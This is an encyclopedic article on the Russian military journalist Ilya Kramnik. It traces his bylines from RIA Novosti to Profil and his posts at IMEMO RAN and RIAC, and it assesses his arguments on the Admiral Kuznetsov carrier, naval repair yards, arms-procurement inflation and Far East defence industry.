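# Ilya Kramnik: Russian military journalist and IMEMO RAN researcher

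## Career in the press, at IMEMO RAN and at the Russian International Affairs Council

Ilya Kramnik (Илья Крамник) is a Russian military journalist and a research fellow at IMEMO RAN, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute of international relations in Moscow. He writes mainly about the navy and about how weapons and military equipment are designed, produced, bought and used. His signed work runs from at least September 2009, when he was writing for the state news agency RIA Novosti, to November 2026, when the business magazine Profil published his article on the arms industry of Siberia and the Far East. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank that publishes analysis by outside authors, also lists him as an expert.

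His usual title is military observer (военный обозреватель). In the Russian press, an *obozrevatel* is a journalist who covers one field over a long period and gives opinions on it under his own name. A military observer covers the armed forces and the arms industry, while a war correspondent reports from the front. It is a civilian title, although some retired officers hold it. The term has no standard English translation, so English texts call Kramnik a "military analyst", a "military commentator", a "reviewer" or a "military observer". All four probably translate the same Russian phrase and don't indicate successive jobs.

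By 2002, military journalism was established enough in Russia to have its own book, *Современная российская военная журналистика* ("Modern Russian Military Journalism"; Pogorely and Safranchuk, 2002), which covers military journalists together with civil-military relations, freedom of speech and the media business. These subjects are connected because a military observer needs the defence ministry's goodwill to get access to exercises and officers, but also has to judge the ministry.

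Kramnik's article on Vostok-2010, an exercise that stretched from the Altai to Vladivostok, is a fair example of his daily work. An American blog on Russian defence policy, which later ran *Not Enough Men or Transports*, translated the piece in full. Kramnik began with the size of the exercise, which involved more than 20,000 troops, 75 aircraft and 40 ships. He compared the contract soldiers of a missile battery with the conscripts of the motorised rifle units, and reported complaints from officers of those units, up to battalion commanders, that the loss of contract soldiers had hurt training. He quoted Konstantin Makiyenko of the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies (CAST), a private defence think tank in Moscow, before giving his own verdict on the reforms of the defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov.

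Kramnik also took part in the debates he wrote about. He spoke at a CAST round table on whether Russia should buy French Mistral helicopter carriers, along with Makiyenko and the journalists Viktor Litovkin and Igor Korotchenko. Litovkin complained afterwards that nobody from the General Staff or the navy had come to give an opinion.

A chronology of Kramnik's career has to rest on bylines, author pages and short institutional notices. These are good evidence for his titles, dates and affiliations, but they don't show how influential he was or how freely he could write. Readers can assess the quality of his judgement only from the articles themselves. The record is also patchy. Old articles often survive because someone happened to translate them, so he may have been busy even in a year with no known texts.

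### The press: from RIA Novosti to Profil

RIA Novosti is a state-controlled news agency. Meduza's *Russian state media runs op-ed titled 'No One Should Remain Alive'* (2025), a report on another writer's column, calls it a "Russian state media outlet". Kramnik's earliest dated text for the agency is *Mistral* (2009), an article of 2 September 2009 on the planned purchase of the French ships. The website RusNavy.com published it in English with the byline "Ilya Kramnik, RIA Novosti military analyst".

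Three more of his RIA Novosti texts are available in translation or summary on the blog that published *Not Enough Men or Transports*. One is an essay on the army and the arms industry, dated 22 April, almost certainly 2010. The Vostok-2010 article followed that summer. The last, on arms prices, probably dates from the winter of 2010–11, because it discusses a newly signed law that let the government finance the year's arms orders before adopting the new armaments programme.

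All this suggests that Kramnik held a staff post at RIA Novosti. The title includes the agency's name, and in the Vostok-2010 article he calls himself RIA Novosti's own observer. The blog also used a portrait of him credited to the agency. The dates he started and left the job are unconfirmed. All four texts come from before December 2013, when President Vladimir Putin dissolved the agency and created the state holding Rossiya Segodnya, which kept the RIA Novosti name. It is not known whether Kramnik still worked there then.

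In March 2014 the owner of the news site Lenta.ru, the businessman Alexander Mamut, dismissed its editor, Galina Timchenko, after a warning from the state media regulator. Much of the newsroom left in protest, and Timchenko later founded Meduza in Latvia. Kramnik's one dated Lenta.ru article is from a year later. The blog post *Not Enough Men or Transports* (28 March 2015) summarises his analysis of a six-day "surprise inspection" of Russian forces that had just ended. As he had at RIA Novosti, Kramnik starts from the exercise, brings in outside specialists (Makiyenko again, and the military commentator Viktor Murakhovsky) and ends with a judgement, in this case that the air force's transport fleet needed high priority.

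So Kramnik wrote for Lenta.ru under the new management. One article cannot show whether he had also written for Timchenko, which matters because staying on through the change was a different decision from arriving after it. The article also doesn't establish that he was on staff. The blogger calls him a military commentator who wrote "for Lenta.ru", whereas for the earlier articles the agency's name had been part of his title.

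The evidence that Kramnik was on staff at Izvestia is about as thin. The daily newspaper belonged by then to National Media Group, a private holding company close to the Kremlin. On 26 December it published his article on the air force's shortage of tanker aircraft. The year appears to be 2018, judging from the aviation news around it. He cites "Izvestia's interlocutor" in the Aerospace Forces, so he was dealing with a military source on the paper's behalf. Staff writers do this, but regular freelancers can too, and no byline title shows which he was.

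Work for Ekspert, a Moscow business weekly, remains unconfirmed. No byline, author page or dated text supports it.

His author page at the magazine Profil, *Илья Крамник*, describes him as "Военный обозреватель, научный сотрудник ИМЭМО РАН" (military observer, research fellow at IMEMO RAN). The newest article there, dated 6 November 2026, is the one on the arms industry in Siberia and the Far East, and it appears in a section with the English name "Military". The date of his first Profil article is not established. His portrait is in a folder labelled August 2018, which would put him at Profil some months before the Izvestia article if the label records the upload date. This is weaker evidence than a dated article, because websites reorganise their files.

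His exact status at *Profil* is also unclear. The description gives his profession and an outside employer but does not call him the magazine's observer. He could equally be a columnist whose main job is at the institute or a staff journalist with a second post. *Profil* presents itself as a business magazine with the legal form of an information agency. Its ownership is unconfirmed.

The date of this work also matters because spreading "false information" about the armed forces has been punishable by prison in Russia since March 2022. Every military observer who publishes in Moscow works under that threat, and readers cannot tell from an author page what Kramnik might have written without it.

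| Outlet | Type and control | Title given to Kramnik | Earliest dated text | Latest dated text | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti | News agency; Russian state | "Military analyst", "military commentator" | 2 September 2009 | Winter 2010–11 (inferred) | Post confirmed, very probably staff |
| Lenta.ru | News site; Alexander Mamut in 2014 | "Military commentator", not tied to the site | March 2015 | March 2015 | Authorship only |
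| Ekspert | Business weekly; control unconfirmed | None found | None found | None found | Unconfirmed |
| Izvestia | Daily newspaper; National Media Group | None found | 26 December 2018 (year inferred) | The same article | Authorship only |
| Profil | Business magazine; control unconfirmed | Military observer, research fellow at IMEMO RAN | Not established | 6 November 2026 | Current author; employment unconfirmed |

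The record has three long gaps: about four years between the last RIA Novosti text and the Lenta.ru article, nearly four years between that article and the Izvestia one, and over three and a half years from the end of 2018 to the summer of 2022. Kramnik may have worked for any of these outlets, or for others, during those years.

### IMEMO RAN

By August 2022 Kramnik was also a researcher at IMEMO RAN, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations. The Soviet leadership set up the institute in 1956 to study the economies and politics of the capitalist world. It is named after Yevgeny Primakov, who directed it in the 1980s and later served as foreign minister and prime minister. It is a state institute, and its researchers advise officials as well as writing for academic readers. It also prepares the Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook, the Stockholm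 International Peace Research Institute's annual survey of armaments and disarmament, and adds its own supplement.

The earliest dated evidence for the post is a short IMEMO news item, which reports that RIAC's website published an article on 12 August 2022 by Kramnik, "Research Fellow at the Center for North American Studies". He therefore held the post by that day, but his start date is unknown.

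Kramnik is a research fellow (научный сотрудник), the second-lowest of the five main research ranks at Russian academic institutes: junior research fellow, research fellow, senior, leading and chief. Many people at this level have a candidate of sciences degree, the rough Russian equivalent of a PhD, but the rank does not require one, so his title does not show whether he has the degree. The position is a research job, not an honorary or visiting one, and carries no authority over a department or programme.

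IMEMO's undated notice *On the SIPRI Yearbook* announces an article by Kramnik about the Russian edition and calls him only a "military observer". It doesn't establish whether he had joined the institute by then, because Profil uses that title alongside his institute one, and whoever wrote the notice may have picked the one that suited the subject. The timing has some bearing on how to read the article, since the notice includes a passage, apparently Kramnik's own, that counts IMEMO and its Stockholm partner among the "most powerful research centers" in their field. That praise is closer to publicity than to a compliment if he already worked there.

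The centre is a slightly unexpected choice for a specialist in ships and weapons. Its head is an expert on American politics and foreign policy who has written a book on the struggle between presidents and Congress, according to *Victoria Zhuravleva*, a speaker's profile from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The United States Navy would be an obvious overlap between her field and Kramnik's, but no source describes his research there.

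His place in that centre is also certain only for August 2022. In November 2026 Profil still gave his institute and rank but did not name a centre. Such descriptions can stay on a website for years after someone has left a job, so Profil's wording is good but not conclusive evidence that he still held the post.

### The label "RIAC Expert"

Both of those articles appeared on the website of RIAC, a think tank whose creation President Dmitry Medvedev ordered in 2010. Its founders included the foreign ministry and the Academy of Sciences. RIAC publishes commentary, organises conferences and keeps a public directory of specialists.

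Kramnik's entry in RIAC's *Experts* directory gives only his name and the label "RIAC Expert". Others in the directory are labelled "RIAC Member", including Sergei Kislyak, who sits in the upper house of the Russian parliament; Andrei Kelin, the ambassador in London; and Vassily Kashin, who directs a research centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Kramnik's label therefore does not make him a member of the council.

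The label "RIAC expert" does not make Kramnik an employee of the council either. Most of the others with that label work elsewhere, including an independent journalist, a researcher at IMEMO and a teacher at MGIMO, the Moscow diplomatic university. The directory also includes a computational biologist at Oxford, who has neither label. It is a list of people whose knowledge the council can draw on, and being on it carries no rank comparable to a post at IMEMO.

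Many other entries in the directory give a degree, an employer or a position, but Kramnik's omits even his IMEMO post. The directory page is undated, so the entry may be older than the post. Neither the entry nor the descriptions from Profil and IMEMO mention where Kramnik studied or whether he served in the armed forces. His documented connection with RIAC is as an author, since IMEMO's two notices each announce an article of his on the council's website.

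## What Kramnik's articles argue about the navy, the arms industry and arms control

Kramnik's most widely reported naval article is about the *Admiral Kuznetsov*, Russia's only aircraft carrier. Izvestia published it on 4 April 2019 under a headline that translates roughly as "What to do with the aircraft carrier: *Admiral Kuznetsov* may not return to service". The newspaper quoted him about the ship in July 2025, by which time the outcomes of most of his predictions were known.

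### The *Admiral Kuznetsov* in 2019

The *Kuznetsov* is a 305-metre carrier of the Soviet Project 1143.5. Its aircraft take off over a ski-jump ramp at the bow, without a catapult. According to The Moscow Times (2025), it was launched in 1985 and entered service in 1991. In October 2018 the ship was under repair near Murmansk in the PD-50, a huge Swedish-built floating dock, when the dock sank. Hawn writes in *Russian Navy Between Practicality and Fantasy*, an essay for the Russia-focused website Riddle, that a pump failure caused a 70-ton crane to fall on the carrier and that Russia had no other dock large enough for it.

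Kramnik asked where the *Kuznetsov*'s repair could now be finished. According to a summary of his article by the American analyst Paul Goble, *Russia's Only Aircraft Carrier May Never Return to Active Service, 'Izvestiya' Says* (2019), naval officers and shipbuilders had promised to have the ship back by the end of 2021. Kramnik reviewed the docks and wharves that could take a vessel of that size and judged the promise wildly optimistic, since the Russian North had no adequate replacement for the PD-50. New facilities would cost an enormous amount, and some people in the defence establishment preferred to spend the money on two frigates (ocean-going escorts) or one nuclear submarine. Kramnik thought the navy might write the carrier off or keep it mainly for training, without a serious combat role.

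Western newspapers turned this into a report that Moscow was about to scrap the carrier. DFRLab's *Is Russia Retiring the Kuznetsov?* (2019) traces the stories to a single anonymous military source in Izvestia, who said, "Not everyone considers the continuation of repair to be appropriate." The source added that some in the navy favoured scrapping the carrier and putting the money into other naval assets. These remarks suggest a disagreement inside the navy, but they are poor evidence of how many officers were on each side and no evidence that a decision had been made.

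Readers also disagreed about what Kramnik wanted. Goble thought Kramnik strongly suggested that the sceptics were right. A U.S. Naval Institute article from that summer complained that the Western press had ignored his options for returning the ship to service and had missed his larger point. It quotes his statement that the Northern Fleet "has chronic infrastructure problems that seriously affect its combat capability". He wanted the navy to have its own repair capacity, so that work on old ships would not delay the building of new ones.

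The second reading is safer because it rests on Kramnik's own words, but both could be true. He could doubt that this ship would return and still care more about the docks. The choice between the carrier and two frigates came from his source, and the wider consequences Goble lists at the end, such as damage to Russia's claim to be a military superpower, seem to be Goble's own comment.

He was right about the deadline. In May 2019 the state-owned United Shipbuilding Corporation still gave 2021 as the year of the carrier's return, but admitted that it could "foresee a certain postponement". It planned to make one dock for the carrier by knocking down the wall between two adjacent 200-metre dry docks at the No. 35 repair yard in Murmansk. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that the combined dock would also have to be lengthened and given a new gate. By November 2021 the ship had still not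 entered the dock. Altair's *Nowy kalendarz remontu Kuzniecowa* (2021), a report in a Polish defence magazine, gave June 2022 as the new docking date and the end of 2023 for the handover to the fleet.

That date passed too. The yard finished its dock work on the underwater hull in 2023, according to The Aviationist's *Russia Considers Retiring its Sole Aircraft Carrier* (2025), and the ship then moved to a permanent berth. In July 2025 Izvestia reported that the refit had stopped. Plunkett relays that report in *Russia may abandon refit of Admiral Kuznetsov* and adds that the carrier had been laid up since it returned from its last deployment in February 2017. Andrei Kostin, whose bank VTB controls the shipbuilding corporation, then told Kommersant that there was no point in repairing it any more. He expected it to be sold or scrapped, The Maritime Executive reported. Hawn, writing after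 mid-December 2025, still described the ship as laid up.

Kramnik's forecast has held for more than seven years, but the reason he gave for it has held up less well. He mainly blamed the lack of a dock. The corporation eventually provided one and the ship went through it, but the ship still didn't return to service. There was also a fire on board in December 2019, which nobody could have foreseen that April. By 2025 the objections were mainly to the ship's age and the cost of the work.

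His broader complaint about repair yards looks stronger. While builders were joining two old docks to make one for the carrier, other ships could not use them, and the U.S. Naval Institute warned that maintenance might get worse for a time. The *Admiral Nakhimov* is a clearer case of the conflict Kramnik described between repair and new construction. The nuclear-powered battlecruiser has been under overhaul since 2006 at Sevmash in Severodvinsk, the yard that builds Russia's nuclear submarines, and had occupied a large dry dock there since 2015. Hawn reports that the war in Ukraine has since made skilled shipyard workers scarce as well. Extra docks would therefore solve less of the problem now than they would have in 2019.

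### The case for a new carrier

The Russian news item *Авианосной державой не быть?* (2025) reprints Kramnik's remarks of July 2025. Because they are quotations in a news report, they are shorter than a signed article and come with less evidence, but they make his position on aircraft carriers much clearer. The item lists him at IMEMO's Center for Strategic Planning Studies, a different centre from the one in the institute's 2022 notice.

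Kramnik wrote that the *Kuznetsov*, afloat since 1985, had an old design and a power plant that had proved unreliable. The ship would be 50 in ten years, and even if it lasted until 2040, that would not be long. He said Russia should use what it had learned from the ship to build another, and that it had shipyards big enough for a hull of that size. In his view, a modern fleet was unthinkable without air support, and a navy without carriers had to rely on aircraft flying from the coast.

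The item's headline combines an expert's view that the repair is inadvisable with the question of whether Russia will stop being a carrier power. The first half is a fair summary, but the second is misleading because Kramnik wanted to retire one carrier in order to build another. The Barents Observer correctly lists him among the analysts who think a new ship should replace the old one.

Kramnik's main opponent in the 2025 debate was Admiral Sergei Avakyants, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who called carriers expensive, ineffective and easy to destroy with modern weapons. Avakyants also said that the future belonged to ships carrying robotic and unmanned systems, a remark easily misattributed to Kramnik because several English reports quote the two men close together. No signed text or quotation was found that gives Kramnik's own view of drones, autonomous weapons or military AI.

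The claim about shipyards is easier to check than the claim about strategy. The *Kuznetsov* was built in Mykolaiv, in what is now Ukraine, where Hawn notes that the Soviet Union had concentrated its best facilities for large ships. No yard in present-day Russia has built a carrier of this size. Size alone may not be the obstacle, since the Zvezda yard near Vladivostok builds large tankers and has a dry dock longer than the *Kuznetsov*. But a carrier also needs a suitable power plant, launching and landing equipment, aircraft, escorts and thousands of trained people. Kramnik has not named a yard, price or building time in his published remarks, so they support the claim that Russia has the space to build a carrier better than the claim that it can build one.

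Whether Russia needs such a ship depends on where its navy is meant to fight. If the fleet is to operate far out in the ocean, Kramnik's point is hard to dispute, because land-based aircraft have limited range and take time to arrive. Another military commentator, Vasily Dandykin, made the same case to Izvestia and pointed to the growing carrier fleets of India and China, The Moscow Times reported. Hawn rejects the premise of an ocean-going fleet. He thinks Russia can sustain a "green-water" navy, one that works in coastal waters and somewhat beyond them, with frigates and small missile ships under the cover of shore-based radar, missiles and aircraft. Such a fleet would normally rely on coastal aviation, and Hawn calls a new carrier a white elephant.

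The *Kuznetsov*'s record does little to support either side. Hawn recalls that during its Syrian deployment the ship moved its aircraft to bases on land because of unspecified problems, which could be evidence against carriers in general or only against this one. The war in Ukraine poses a bigger problem for Kramnik's argument. By Hawn's count, Ukraine has sunk or badly damaged 15 or 16 Russian ships since 2022, with almost no fleet of its own, using missiles and drone boats that cost about $200,000 each. Most of that happened in the enclosed Black Sea, and a carrier in the Barents Sea or the Pacific would face different dangers. Still, anyone who argues for spending so much on a single ship needs to answer Avakyants's point about survival, and Kramnik doesn't do so in his published remarks.

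### Inflation and transport aircraft

In a RIA Novosti article from the winter of 2010–11, Kramnik argued that inflation had disrupted Russian rearmament for years and would probably continue to do so, according to a summary on Russian Defense Policy, an American blog that translated several of his early pieces. Russia plans its arms purchases through a state armaments programme, which runs for about ten years, and an annual state defence order, which turns the programme into contracts.

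The government sets a sum in roubles years ahead, and if the cost of steel, engines and labour rises faster than planners assumed, that sum buys fewer weapons. At 8% annual inflation, it loses about a third of its purchasing power in five years. Ships are especially exposed because they take so long to build. The shipyard either takes the loss or asks for more money, in which case the navy cuts something else.

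Later events support this point. In April 2025 the Russian government announced a plan to spend 8 trillion roubles, about $100 billion, on the navy, and Hawn doubts that it can find the money. Consumer prices had risen by 9.5% in 2024 alone. It is therefore hard to tell from the total how many ships the navy will get until the government also states how many years the plan covers and how much inflation it assumes. The same questions apply to Kramnik's own proposal for a new carrier.

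Kramnik's Lenta.ru article of March 2015, on the surprise inspection of Russian forces, described a shortage of transport aircraft that would matter if war came at short notice. He listed the aircraft that the air force was expecting: the light Il-112, the medium Il-214 and a future heavy type known as PAK TA. He concluded that Russia would have trouble moving combat-ready forces to the Arctic and the Far East unless military transport aviation got a high priority. He also wrote that Russia needed new tanker aircraft, a subject he returned to in Izvestia in December 2018. A blogger, not Kramnik, mocked the PAK TA as an outbreak of Soviet "giantism".

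The two smaller aircraft did not solve the problem. The only Il-112 prototype to fly crashed near Moscow in August 2021, killing its crew. The Il-214 began as a joint project with India. After India withdrew, the designers started again under the name Il-276. Kramnik was right to warn about priority, but priority alone would not have produced a working light transport.

In January 2016 RIAC published Kramnik's response to "The Illusion of Effectiveness", a commentary on the air force by Pavel Baev, a professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, in the Russian business outlet RBC. As RIAC presented it, Baev argued that since mid-2014 the political display of air power had reached a critical level while funding fell sharply and equipment wore out. RIAC introduced Kramnik as head of Lenta.ru's defence and security desk, which confirms that he was on the staff there. Baev's complaint about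 worn-out equipment overlaps with what Kramnik had written about transports ten months earlier, but Kramnik had concluded only that one neglected branch needed money first, whereas Baev questioned the air force's strategy as a whole.

### Industry east of the Urals

Distance comes up again in "Prospects for the development of the defence industry of Siberia and the Far East", which Profil published on 6 November 2026. According to the magazine's summary, the two regions have a special place in Russia's arms industry, and developing industry east of the Urals should be a national priority for the coming decades. The summary gives no reason for this recommendation other than the regions' special place.

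A region's special place does not by itself justify giving it priority, since the region may already have enough factories or more money may do more good elsewhere. To justify priority for the east, Kramnik would need to show that eastern plants have an advantage that western ones lack, or that the forces in the east suffer because their suppliers are too far away.

Both arguments can be made, whether or not Kramnik makes them. Ukraine has repeatedly struck the dockyards at Sevastopol, and Hawn describes a December 2025 underwater drone attack on a submarine in Novorossiysk harbour. Pacific yards are much farther from that danger. Russia's fleets are also so far apart that ships take a very long time to move between them, so the Pacific Fleet benefits from having builders and repairers nearby. If the transport fleet is as weak as Kramnik thought in 2015, it also makes sense to produce more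 of what the eastern forces need close to them.

The Amur shipyard in Komsomolsk-on-Amur has shipbuilding capacity to develop. On 1 July 2026 the regional news site EastRussia reported that the yard had launched the *Shtorm*, a small missile ship for the Pacific Fleet, during its 90th anniversary celebrations. The governor of Khabarovsk Territory, Dmitry Demeshin, said that all the ship's components were substitutes for imported ones, and the yard had already laid down more ships of the same project. Over its history the yard has built 57 nuclear submarines, 42 diesel ones and more than 100 surface ships. However, nearly all of the nuclear submarines date from the Soviet period, so they show what the yard could do with Soviet orders and a Soviet workforce. A small missile ship is much easier to build than a nuclear submarine.

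Labour is the obvious difficulty. The launch report gives a confident account of the yard's staff and its supply of young specialists, but five weeks later EastRussia's report on the shortage of shipbuilders (2026) described an acute lack of workers across the Far East. Shipbuilding vacancies rose in the first half of 2025 by 80% in Khabarovsk Territory, where the Amur yard is, and by 23% in Primorye, the region around Vladivostok. Up to four employers sometimes compete for one applicant, and they are short of welders, pipe fitters, electricians and designers. The vacancy figures come from a recruitment website, which makes them better evidence than the launch report, which is based on the governor's announcement on the messaging service MAX.

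The shortage arguably supports Kramnik's timescale, since it takes decades to train a workforce and persuade people to move to the Far East and stay there. But it also means that new orders could make matters worse at first, as yards bid for the same welders and raise one another's costs. South Korea's yards, which are also short of workers, raised the share of foreigners in their workforce from 5% in 2021 to 18% in 2024. Secrecy would make that much harder for a Russian yard building warships. The case for priority is reasonable on grounds of safety and distance, but it depends on housing, wages and training at least as much as on new factories.

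### What an arms yearbook is for

Kramnik's article on the SIPRI Yearbook is about recording the arms trade, military spending and conflicts, while the others discuss what Russia should build. RIAC published it, and a notice on IMEMO's website links to it under the title "Crisis Issue of SIPRI Yearbook". The notice gives no year, but it uses the institute's full name, which has included Primakov's since 2015, so the article probably appeared that year or later. Kramnik was at IMEMO by August 2022, and the article may have appeared before or after he joined.

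Kramnik opens by joking that talk of a growing threat has become as much of a platitude as saying that Atlantic cyclones make the weather in St Petersburg. "Nevertheless, every process must be recorded," he writes, because the work of SIPRI and IMEMO gives people a scientific basis for their view of what is happening. A yearbook is useful when it records what changed, in which country and by how much, because readers can then test the general claim that the world has become more dangerous.

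That is a good argument for the figures in the Swedish original, but it applies less easily to the supplement that IMEMO writes for the Russian edition, which consists of analysis by Russian scholars. IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), the supplement to the 2021 yearbook, has chapters on relations with NATO, a possible successor to the START nuclear treaty, the monitoring of nuclear warheads, and cyberwarfare. Its published description calls the invasion of Ukraine the "special military operation", the Russian government's term. Readers can still learn a great deal from it about how Moscow's specialists see arms control, but its analysis is a different kind of evidence from a table of arms transfers.

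Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging the data on nuclear forces that the treaty required. Because less official information is available, outside estimates by institutes such as SIPRI matter more, and it is also more important to know who made them.
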